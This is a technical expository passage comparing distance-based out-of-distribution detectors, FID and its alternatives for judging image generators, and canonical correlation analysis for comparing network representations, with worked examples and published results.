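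Much of the problem with Mahalanobis distance comes from vector length. In SwinV2, longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the input was familiar. Artificially lengthening the vectors of unfamiliar images made the images easier to detect, and shortening the vectors made them harder. Plain black or other single-colour images often passed as familiar, apparently because they activate the network weakly and so produce short vectors.

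Suppose an unfamiliar vector is as long as a class mean but points 30° away from it. If both have length 20, they are 10.4 units apart. If both have length 5, they are only 2.6 units apart. With a shared standard deviation of 4 along the line between vector and mean, the longer vector is 2.6 standard deviations from the mean and the shorter one only 0.65, although the angle is the same.

Müller and Hein's correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and does the same to each new input. They tested it on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images:

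| Detector | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 |

Normalising the vectors improved the plain Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose training recipe already produces vectors of similar length, so normalising had little to correct. On NINCO, SwinV2's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 simple tests with synthetic images, where an FPR95 of 10% or more counted as a failure. Three networks failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests with the plain distance and none after normalising.

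The relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data from the plain Mahalanobis distance. It separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones slightly better than the plain distance before normalising, but less well afterwards. It may have been compensating for some of the variation in length that normalising removes.

### A separate Gaussian for each class

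Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues published in 2023, gives each class's Gaussian its own covariance instead of a shared one and scores an input by its density under the whole mixture. DDU also trains the network with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances. This is meant to help keep the features of unfamiliar inputs away from those of familiar ones.

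Müller and Hein note that such mixtures have worked on small datasets, but attempts to apply them to ImageNet networks without retraining had not succeeded by 2025. One likely reason is that ImageNet has too few images per class to estimate a full covariance matrix for each class. Feature length seems to matter for DDU as well, since Haas and colleagues found in 2023 that normalising the features during both training and testing improved results on DDU's benchmark.

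### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption. They divide each training vector by its length and store it, then score a new input by the Euclidean distance from its normalised vector to the k-th nearest stored one. For ImageNet they used k = 1,000.

This distance also gives an estimate of density. If the k-th nearest of n stored vectors lies at distance r from the input, a fraction k/n of the data lies within r, and the density is roughly that fraction divided by the volume of the neighbourhood. Normalised vectors with m entries lie on a sphere whose surface has m − 1 dimensions, so the volume grows as r^(m−1). A larger r therefore means a lower density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r gives the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is familiar. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally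 likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions.

Normalising is essential to the method's success. With a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, which pulls together the vectors of images from the same class, average FPR95 on ImageNet was 38.5%. Without normalising, it was 61 percentage points higher, or about 99.5%. That is worse than random scores, so the raw distances were misleading as well as uninformative. Familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors tend to lie far from one another. (Müller and Hein found networks in which unfamiliar images had the longer vectors, so length alone is not a reliable detector either.)

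On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 54.7% and Mahalanobis distance 87.4%. The gap was smaller on the small images of CIFAR-10, where nearest neighbours averaged 29.2% and Mahalanobis distance 37.9%. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five unfamiliar sets there, but its average was higher because it accepted 68% and 84% of the images in the other two as familiar.

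The training method mattered about as much as the choice of detector. Switching from ordinary to contrastive training lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 from 54.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet and from 29.2% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10.

### Reconstruction error

PCA can also serve as a detector. We fit the components to familiar features, keep the first q, and measure how much of a new vector they fail to capture. If μ is the mean and the columns of U are the q directions we keep, the *reconstruction error* of a feature vector z is

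e(z) = ‖(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)‖.

Reconstruction error doesn't measure how far a point lies along the directions we keep. The four feature vectors used earlier to explain PCA have mean (5, 4) and vary mostly along the diagonal. If we keep only the diagonal direction, the point (8, 1) has an error of 4.24, while (8, 7) has an error of 0 because it lies on the diagonal through the mean. The point (105, 104) lies on the same line, so its error is also 0, although it is far from all the data.

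An RBF kernel removes this weakness. In the earlier example with training points at 0, 1 and 10 and σ = 1, ordinary PCA with one component reconstructs every point on the line perfectly. Kernel PCA with one component gives these errors in the kernel's feature space:

| Point | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

The error is high both at 1,000 and in the gap at 5, where linear PCA would detect nothing. The kernel doesn't distinguish 5 from 1,000, so both get the same error.

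This score is closely related to density. If we keep no components at all, the squared error is

‖Φ(z) − μ‖² = constant − 2 × (average kernel value between z and the training points),

where μ is now the mean in feature space. The average kernel value is a standard density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on every training point. Keeping q components then forgives variation in the directions where familiar data vary most. Fang and colleagues prove that the error equals the length of the part of the vector that lies in the discarded directions. Mahalanobis distance treats those directions differently, since it uses every component but divides each squared displacement by its variance.

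### The kernel PCA detector

Fang and colleagues introduced their detector in 2024 and extended it in 2025. They started from the nearest-neighbour detector and built a kernel out of its two ingredients, normalising and Euclidean distance:

1. **Normalise.** Divide each feature vector by its length. Familiar and unfamiliar vectors often differ in length, which shifts their means apart, and PCA can centre new inputs only on the familiar mean.
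2. **Apply a Gaussian kernel** to the normalised vectors. An explicit map with a few thousand coordinates, from random Fourier features or the Nyström method, stands in for the full Gram matrix.
3. **Fit the components.** Compute the mean and covariance of the mapped training features and keep the q leading directions. Fang and colleagues choose the smallest q that explains a set share of the variance.
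4. **Score a new input.** Normalise and map its feature vector, subtract the training mean, and compute the reconstruction error. Flag the input if the error is above the threshold.

The Nyström version needed enough components to explain over 99% of the variance, so it relies on directions in which familiar data hardly vary to detect unfamiliar inputs. The random Fourier version worked best with components that explained a smaller share of the variance.

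### Results on ImageNet

Fang and colleagues report the following averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training:

| Detector | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 87.4 | 55.5 |
| Linear PCA | 84.4 | 57.5 |
| Linear PCA, normalised | 58.4 | 83.9 |
| Nearest neighbour, normalised | 54.0 | 85.0 |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström with random landmarks | 49.9 | 87.2 |
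| Kernel PCA, random Fourier features | 48.6 | 87.5 |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström with selected landmarks | 38.2 | 91.0 |

Normalising the feature vectors to equal length lowered the FPR95 of linear PCA by 26 points, and adding the Gaussian kernel lowered it by about another 10. Unequal vector lengths therefore explain much of why raw features fail here. With equal lengths, plain nearest-neighbour distance comes within about 5 points of kernel PCA with random Fourier features.

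The best version gained another 10 to 12 points from its choice of landmarks, the training images that the Nyström method uses to represent the data. Fang and colleagues chose the images on which the classifier was least confident, reasoning that these lie near the edge of the familiar region. Choosing those on which it was most confident gave 58.2%, no better than normalised linear PCA. This last gain comes from the classifier's outputs, which the other detectors in the table don't use, rather than from the kernel.

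Without normalising, the Gaussian kernel with random Fourier features had an FPR95 of 94.9% and an AUROC of 50.6%, no better than random scores. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that normalising is indispensable, but the poor result may be partly due to the choice of bandwidth. A very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like linear PCA, which had an FPR95 of 84.4% on the same raw features, so some bandwidth should have done better than chance. Normalising also puts all distances between 0 and 2, which makes a workable bandwidth easier to find.

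The features have to come from late in the network. The best kernel detector had an FPR95 of about 80% on the first two of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers, 62% on the third and 38% on the last.

The ranking changes with the network. These are Fang and colleagues' FPR95 figures (in per cent) for a ResNet-50 with contrastive training and for ViT-B/16:

| Detector | Contrastive ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
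|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 38.5 | 56.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| Kernel PCA, random Fourier features | 32.1 | 51.3 |
| Kernel PCA, selected landmarks | 20.1 | 41.9 |

On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ had the best FPR95 and the best AUROC (91.3%) of the four. Combining the two kernel detectors lowered FPR95 to 32.2%, which Fang and colleagues call a new state of the art. Although the combination beat Mahalanobis++ at the 95% threshold, it was worse overall, with an AUROC of 88.6%.

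ReAct, a detector that doesn't measure distance, caps unusually large feature values and then scores the network's output. Its FPR95 on the ordinary ResNet-50 was 31.4%, lower than any figure in the first table. Combining ReAct with the best kernel detector gave 15.3%, the lowest in the comparison. When combined with ReAct, kernel PCA with random Fourier features reached 17.7%, and a version of linear PCA that divides the error by the vector's length reached 18.7%. Adding ReAct therefore removes most of the kernel's advantage over linear PCA, unless we also select the landmarks.

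All of these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing one of the methods, and their results don't fully agree. Müller and Hein found Mahalanobis++ ahead of nearest neighbours on all 44 ImageNet networks, including a contrastive ResNet-50 (44.5% against 47.0%). Fang and colleagues found nearest neighbours ahead on a contrastive ResNet-50 with a different mix of unfamiliar images. The evidence that normalising helps is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the normalised detectors. Müller and Hein found that normalising helped on 41 of 44 networks, and the other two groups each found that it helped on a ResNet-50.

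### Running cost and tuning

Kernel PCA needs only its map, the mean and the kept directions once it is fitted, whereas nearest-neighbour search needs the stored training vectors. Fang and colleagues measured both on ImageNet with ResNet-50, not counting the time to compute the features:

| Detector | Time per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all 1.28 million vectors | 15.6 ms | 20 GiB |
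| Kernel PCA, random Fourier features | 0.46 ms | 93 MiB |
| Kernel PCA, selected landmarks | 0.21 ms | 83 MiB |

Their 2024 paper gives an even lower time for the random Fourier version, 0.086 ms.

Nearest-neighbour search doesn't need all the vectors, so the comparison overstates the practical difference. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of them and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 hardly changed (from 54.7% to 54.3% with ordinary training, and from 38.5% to 39.2% with contrastive training). The search then added no measurable time to running the network, and storage would fall to about 200 MiB, based on Fang and colleagues' figures.

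Kernel PCA also has more settings to choose than the nearest-neighbour detector, which has one main setting, k, or Mahalanobis++, which has none. Fang and colleagues found that kernel PCA's bandwidth needs careful tuning, especially in the version with selected landmarks, and they list this as a limitation. Tuning is difficult because the unfamiliar inputs aren't known in advance, and a bandwidth that works for textures may not work for other kinds of input.

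### When distance fails for another reason

Distance can fail to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs even when all vectors have equal length. Fang and colleagues cite an example by Li and colleagues (2024) in which nearest-neighbour distance fails when the familiar data lie on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. A point in the gap between two layers is off the sheet but can still be close to many points on it.

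A simpler version has familiar points at every whole number along two parallel lines that are 1 unit apart. A new familiar point halfway between two neighbours on one line is 0.5 from each of them. An unfamiliar point halfway between the lines can also be 0.5 from its two nearest neighbours, one on each line, so with k = 2 the two inputs get the same score. If the training points were ten times as dense, the familiar point's score would fall to 0.05 and the unfamiliar point's would stay close to 0.5, so the method fails in this example because there is too little data for the shape.

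It is unclear how often network features have this problem. Li and colleagues' detector accounts for the local direction of the surface, but in Fang and colleagues' tests it was only slightly better than nearest neighbours. With contrastive training, its FPR95 was 37.3% against 38.5% on ImageNet and 9.9% against 11.1% on CIFAR-10. Curved surfaces therefore seem to explain much less of the error on these networks than vector length does.

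Dominant directions may be a bigger problem outside image classifiers. In language models where two directions hold 98% of the variance, those directions still determine most of the distance after each vector is divided by its length. A nearest-neighbour or Gaussian-kernel detector could then miss an input that is unusual only in a low-variance direction. Mahalanobis++ rescales every direction, so it should be less likely to miss it, provided there are enough inputs to estimate the covariance.

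## How are two sets of features compared as distributions?

Researchers judge an image generator by comparing the whole set of feature vectors from its pictures with the set from real ones, whereas out-of-distribution detectors score one input at a time. The usual score, the Fréchet distance, compares only the means and covariances of the two sets. Mixture and kernel methods can detect other differences, but each also misses some.

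### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues introduced the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) in 2017. It takes three steps:

1. Run both sets of pictures through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and keep the 2,048 numbers from the layer before the output.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set.
3. Treat each set as a single Gaussian and calculate

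FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better.

This formula gives the squared *Wasserstein distance*, W₂², between the two Gaussians. W₂² is the lowest average squared distance over all ways of matching the probability in one distribution to the probability in the other. In one dimension, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so Gaussians with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2 have an FID of 9 + 1 = 10.

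Estimating such large covariance matrices takes many images, and with too few, FID comes out too high. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared real CIFAR images with other real CIFAR images and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per set but 1.99 with 25,000.

This bias can put two models in the wrong order, because its size depends on the model. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) built two artificial distributions in 2,048 dimensions whose true FIDs from a reference were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the order was wrong in all 100 trials, whereas with 100,000 samples it was right in all 100.

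### What means and covariances miss

FID depends only on means and covariances, so more samples don't help it distinguish distributions that differ only in other ways. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −0.9 and 0.9, each with variance 0.19, has mean 0 and variance 0.19 + 0.9² = 1. The FID between this mixture and a standard Gaussian is therefore exactly 0, even though the mixture has two peaks.

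Chen showed that this can happen with images. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, which is better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs. The small sample inflates the FID of the photographs, because their mean and covariance weren't adjusted to match.

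FID is never higher than the true W₂², even when the features aren't Gaussian. The average squared distance in any matching depends only on the means and covariances of the matched pairs, so a Gaussian matching with the same means and covariances has the same average squared distance. A high FID (from enough samples) therefore proves that the feature distributions differ, but they can also differ when FID is low.

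### A distance between mixtures

One natural remedy is to describe each set by a Gaussian mixture instead of a single Gaussian. No closed formula gives W₂ between two mixtures. Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, therefore defined a substitute, MW₂, which we can compute in two steps:

1. Use the FID formula to calculate W₂² between every component k of the first mixture and every component l of the second.
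2. Decide how much weight wₖₗ to move from component k to component l. The amounts leaving each component must add up to its weight in the first mixture, and the amounts arriving must add up to the weight in the second. MW₂² is the lowest possible value of Σ wₖₗ W₂²(k, l).

The second step is a small linear program whose size depends on the number of components and not on the dimension.

In the example, the standard Gaussian has only one component, so half of its weight has to go to each peak. The squared Wasserstein distance to each peak is 0.9² + (1 − √0.19)² = 0.81 + 0.32, so MW₂² is about 1.13 and, unlike FID, distinguishes the two distributions.

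But 1.13 greatly overstates the difference, since the true W₂² is only about 0.06. In one dimension, the optimal matching keeps the points in order, so here it sends negative points to the left peak and positive points to the right one. MW₂ excludes this matching because it is restricted to matchings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. It has to send a complete copy of the Gaussian, at half weight, to each peak, so many points cross to the far side. Because MW₂ is minimised over fewer matchings than W₂, it can never be lower. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè et al., 2024) therefore uses it as an upper bound on W₂ that is easy to compute.

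Delon and Desolneux also prove that MW₂ exceeds W₂ by at most √(2T₁) + √(2T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are the average total variances of the components in the two mixtures. This bound is loose in high dimensions. If every component has variance 1 in each of 2,048 directions, the bound is 128.

### Applying the mixture distance to images

Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, built an image score called WaM on this distance. They first tested whether the features of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images are Gaussian in four networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with a given distribution, rejected a Gaussian for every feature in all four. With this many images the test would detect even small deviations, but these are not small. The features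 are averages of ReLU outputs, so they can't be negative, and many are close to zero.

To compute WaM, Luzi and colleagues take the logarithm of each feature, fit a mixture with full covariances to each set of images and calculate MW₂ between the two mixtures. They chose the number of components, K, at the bend in the AIC curve for the validation images, which gave 10 for ResNet-18, 15 for Inception-v3 and 40 for the other two. Fitting a 20-component mixture took about 100 seconds and calculating the distance took another 60, compared with about 20 seconds for FID.

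These mixtures are too large for the 50,000 images in each comparison. Forty components leave an average of 1,250 images each, but the features have 2,048 dimensions, so a typical component's covariance matrix has no inverse unless the software adds some variance. Inception-v3 has about 3,300 images per component, or 1.6 per dimension, which is enough to invert the matrix but not to estimate it well. Only ResNet-18, with 5,000 images per component and 512 dimensions, has a comfortable number. (The reference set was the whole ImageNet training set, so its mixture doesn't have this problem.)

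Luzi and colleagues then altered images by at most 0.25% per pixel, too little to see, in ways designed to shift the mean or the covariance of their Inception features. They did this to real validation images and to images from BigGAN, an image generator:

| Images and target | FID before | FID after | WaM² before | WaM² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, mean | 3.7 | 46.6 | 237.0 | 280.0 |
| Real, covariance | 3.7 | 113.0 | 237.0 | 422.5 |
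| BigGAN, mean | 55.7 | 154.2 | 378.4 | 424.3 |
| BigGAN, covariance | 55.7 | 125.7 | 378.4 | 540.8 |

In the first row, FID rises by a factor of 12.7 and WaM² by a factor of 1.2, so Luzi and colleagues conclude that WaM is far less sensitive to invisible changes. They report a similar result for random noise on real images, but the two scores were about equally sensitive to noise on BigGAN images.

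I don't find the ratios convincing. WaM² is already 237 when both sets are real, so any later rise looks small by comparison. In absolute terms, both scores rose by about 43 in the first row and WaM² rose more in the second, although the logarithm means that the units differ. Judged by ratios, WaM is also insensitive to changes it should detect, since replacing real images with BigGAN images multiplies FID by 15 but WaM² by only 1.6.

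The high starting value may come from MW₂ itself. For example, a standard Gaussian is almost identical to an equal mixture of Gaussians at −0.5 and 0.5 with variance 0.75. The true W₂² between them is about 0.0002, but MW₂² is 0.27. If the fitting procedure divides two similar sets into components in different ways, that raises the MW₂ between them.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Kernels offer a way to compare distributions without fitting a density. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) maps every point into the kernel's feature space and measures the distance between the two means there:

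MMD² = ‖E Φ(x) − E Φ(y)‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from the first distribution and y and y′ from the second. To estimate it, we average the kernel over all pairs of different points within each set, add the two averages and subtract twice the average over pairs with one point from each set. Leaving out each point's pair with itself makes the estimate unbiased, so its average is correct at any sample size.

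With an RBF kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But it can be tiny for distributions that differ a lot, depending on the bandwidth σ. For the standard Gaussian and the two-peaked mixture, MMD² is 0.043 with σ = 0.5, 0.011 with σ = 1 and 0.00003 with σ = 3. A wide kernel is nearly a low-degree polynomial over the range of the data, so MMD then depends mainly on the means and variances, which are the same for these two distributions.

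Bińkowski and colleagues' *Kernel Inception Distance* (KID) is the squared MMD between Inception features with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³. KID removes FID's bias but can still miss differences between distributions, because a cubic kernel compares only the averages of products of up to three features. As Chen points out, KID is zero whenever all these averages agree. They agree in the example, where both distributions are symmetric about zero, so KID is zero too.

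*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposed CMMD, which uses an RBF kernel with σ = 10 and takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. CMMD multiplies the squared MMD by 1,000 to make the values easier to read. Computing the MMD for 30,000 images took 0.07 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance. CMMD also gave consistent values for small sets of images, whereas FID needed more than 20,000 images.

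They compared CMMD with human judgement using Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in steps. Raters saw pictures from the full model beside pictures from a version that they had stopped early, for 1,633 prompts:

| Score | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
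| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID both gave better scores to the worse pictures. KID is an MMD, so replacing the Fréchet distance with MMD can't have fixed the ranking. CLIP features are the more likely cause, although CMMD also uses a different kernel. The study is strong evidence against FID in this case, but it covers two versions of a single model.

CMMD may also miss most differences in spread because of its bandwidth, σ = 10. If CLIP vectors are scaled to length 1, as is common, squared distances between them are at most 4. Every kernel value then lies between 0.98 and 1, where the kernel is nearly linear in squared distance, so CMMD would measure little more than the distance between the two mean vectors. That would explain why it needs so few samples. Jayasumana and colleagues report that the bandwidth did not much affect the overall trends, which fits this explanation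 if the sets they compared differed mainly in their means.

### Does MMD lose power in high dimensions?

MMD began as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference at a fixed rate of false alarms. MMD's estimation error shrinks as 1/√n whatever the dimension, so many researchers believed that MMD works well in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) objected in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that a small error does not help if MMD itself shrinks faster.

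They argued that earlier simulations had often made the problem easier as dimension grew, for instance by shifting the mean in every coordinate. For a fair comparison, they held constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much information separates two distributions. Two Gaussians whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate meet this condition. In their simulations, the power of MMD then fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. For Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction and means a distance δ apart, they derived

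MMD² ≈ δ² / (σ² (1 + 2/σ²)^(d/2 + 1)).

If σ is much smaller than √d, MMD² falls exponentially with dimension. The median heuristic gives σ ≈ √d, and MMD² is then about δ²/(e·d), where e ≈ 2.718. This is close to the largest value any bandwidth can give. For the two earlier classes in 4,096 dimensions, with centres 4 units apart, it is 0.0014.

The objection is correct, but the loss is slower than 1/d because the random error also shrinks. At the median bandwidth, with n points from each distribution, the error in MMD² has a standard deviation of roughly 2√2/(e·n·√d) when the distributions are the same. Dividing the true MMD² by this standard deviation gives δ²n/(2√2·√d), so the sample needed to detect a given shift grows as √d. Going from 64 to 4,096 dimensions multiplies it by 8. For the two classes, about 34 points from each are enough to put MMD² three standard deviations above zero,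 even though a single pair of distances is almost useless.

Whether the loss matters also depends on how real distributions differ. If a poor generator shifts many features at once, extra dimensions add evidence as well as noise. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, tested this on Inception features by blurring ImageNet pictures, covering parts of them with faint squares or mixing in photographs of faces. With 5,000 or more images, MMD ranked the severity of all three kinds of damage better than FID did. So Reddi and colleagues' result doesn't mean that MMD is weak in practice, at least compared with FID.

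Differences in spread are a more serious problem. Suppose two Gaussians in 4,096 dimensions have the same mean, but every coordinate has variance 1 in the first and 1.01 in the second. With the median bandwidth, the average kernel values are:

| Pairs | Average kernel value |
|---|---|
| Both points from the first | 0.3679 |
| One from each | 0.3660 |
| Both points from the second | 0.3642 |

The value for mixed pairs is almost exactly halfway between the other two, so the terms in MMD² cancel and leave about 0.00001. With 100 points from each distribution, this remainder is less than a tenth of the random error. The gap between the first and last rows is 0.0037, about three times its own random error.

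Chen uses this gap to answer the objection. His test, ZID, combines MMD-like statistics with the difference between the two within-set averages, at two bandwidths and on a similarity graph. The sign of the difference shows whether generated images vary too little or too much, which FID and KID can't. In simulations with 100 dimensions and 100 points per sample, KID detected 5% to 25% reductions in spread in less than a quarter of runs. In tests on pretrained image generators, ZID correctly identified the loss of variety caused by setting too high the parameter that makes images follow their category more closely.

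Related tests of whether two sets of variables depend on each other have a similar weakness. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports that a test based on distance correlation has no useful power in high dimensions to detect purely nonlinear dependence when no individual coordinates correlate.

### Current practice and human judgement

FID remains the standard score in 2026 despite these problems. Berthet and colleagues call it the de facto standard, and *M3-Score* (2026) describes it as the most frequently reported measure for synthetic medical images. Researchers increasingly report other scores alongside it. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) adds CMMD, and *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) adds precision, recall and the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. Precision measures how realistic the generated images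 are, and recall measures how much of the real images' variety they cover. Both rely on nearest neighbours, so hubs can distort them. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses DINOv2 as its main feature space and keeps Inception only for comparison.

The move to DINOv2 follows a large 2023 study of human judgements by Stein and colleagues. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports that the study found Inception features agreed poorly with people's judgements of modern generators. For example, FID underrated diffusion models on pictures of faces, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) adds that DINOv2 features agreed best with people for almost every score in the study, whereas features from another network,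 SimCLRv2, showed almost no agreement for any score. The choice of network therefore seems to matter more than the choice of distance.

Berthet and colleagues propose a different distance, MIND. It projects both sets of features onto random directions, sorts the projected values and averages the squared differences between values of equal rank. This is the same ordered matching that gave 0.06 in the one-dimensional example, repeated over many directions. MIND with 5,000 images correlated highly with FID on 50,000, and it was over 100 times faster to compute. It was also harder to manipulate. The researchers took 4,096 copies of one picture and altered them invisibly so that their features matched the mean and covariance of real features. This cut FID to 11% of its original value and MMD to 12%, but MIND only to 31%. They did not compare MIND with human ratings, and its correlation with FID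 is not evidence that it matches human judgment.

Better features leave some problems unsolved. *M3-Score* points out that CLIP learned from natural images, so it may suit medical scans poorly. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID behaves differently with different sets of real reference images, and that switching to KID or to DINOv2 features did not remove this dependence. *GPIC* (2026) reports that versions of DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens that reduce unusually long feature vectors, consistently give lower Fréchet distances than versions without them. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same network, the same reference images and, for FID, the same number of samples.

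## How can two networks be compared when their neurons do not correspond?

When two networks process the same inputs, the rows of their feature tables match because each row represents an input, but the columns represent neurons and do not correspond. A similarity score therefore should not depend on the order of the neurons, and researchers disagree about which other transformations should leave it unchanged. Invariance to rotations is a reasonable default. Canonical correlation analysis is invariant to all invertible linear transformations, which makes its score meaningless when there are fewer inputs than neurons.

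### Which changes count as no change?

An *invariance* is a change to a representation that leaves a similarity score the same. From strictest to loosest, the main options are to ignore:

1. **Permutations**, which reorder the neurons, as in the earlier example with two swapped neurons.
2. **Rotations** (including reflections), which turn the whole cloud of points without changing any distance within it. Reordering the neurons is a special case.
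3. **Rotations and uniform scaling**, which also multiplies every vector by the same number.
4. **All invertible linear maps**, which can also stretch some directions more than others, as long as they don't flatten any.

The four feature vectors used earlier to explain PCA become (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) after centring. The table applies four changes to them and shows how much difference remains under four measures, which the rest of this section explains:

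| Change | Distance after matching neurons | Distance after best rotation | Angle after best rotation | 1 − mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the neurons | 0 | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| Rotate by 45° | 3.42 | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| Double every vector | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0° | 0 |
| Halve the spread along the diagonal | 2 | 2 | 18.4° | 0 |

The argument for the loosest option, ignoring all invertible linear maps, is that the next layer can undo them. If we multiply the feature vectors by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹, the output stays the same. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a measure that ignores such maps.

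*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity measure should not ignore stretching of the features, because stretching affects training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along directions of large variance, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns. Rotating the features has no such effect if the initial weights are random Gaussians. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar large principal components, and a measure that ignores stretching treats agreement in these the same as agreement in tiny ones.

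This objection assumes that large variance is a sign of importance, which isn't always true, as the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues showed.

### Canonical correlation analysis

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, looks for a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. If X and Y are the two centred representations, the first canonical correlation is

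ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv),

where the maximum is over all weights w and v. The next pair of sums maximises the same correlation but must be uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the narrower layer runs out of directions.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give the solution, which has three steps:

1. Write the correlation as wᵀΣ_XY v / (√(wᵀΣ_X w) · √(vᵀΣ_Y v)), where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the two covariance matrices and Σ_XY holds the covariances between the neurons of one network and those of the other.
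2. Whiten both representations by substituting w = Σ_X^(−½) a and v = Σ_Y^(−½) b. The correlation becomes aᵀMb divided by the lengths of a and b, where M = Σ_X^(−½) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−½).
3. Compute the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, which writes M as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The stretching factors, called singular values, are the canonical correlations, and the columns of U and V give the weights.

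The invariance comes from whitening. If we apply an invertible linear map to X, whitening removes the stretching, so the new whitened X differs from the old one by at most a rotation, which leaves the singular values of M unchanged. In the last row of the table, both versions whiten to (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both canonical correlations are 1.

To get a single score, researchers usually average the canonical correlations or their squares, as Klabunde and colleagues describe.

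### Fewer inputs than neurons

CCA gives a perfect score to any two representations that have full rank and at least as many neurons as inputs. Suppose we run 1,000 photographs through two layers of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron produces a list of 1,000 numbers, and if the lists in each layer are varied enough, weighted sums of them can produce every possible centred list. Each layer can then reproduce any pattern in the other exactly, so every canonical correlation is 1, and this would still be true if we replaced one network's outputs with random numbers.

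Other measures with the same invariance have the same limitation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if two representations have the same width and their rank equals the number of inputs, an invertible matrix can transform one into the other. Any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps therefore gives both representations the same similarity to any third one.

The score is also inflated when there are only somewhat more inputs than neurons. For two unrelated layers of 512 random neurons, the mean squared canonical correlation is about 512/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. This gives 0.51 with 1,000 inputs, 0.26 with 2,000 and still 0.05 with 10,000. With 1,000 inputs, at least 25 of the correlations are exactly 1.

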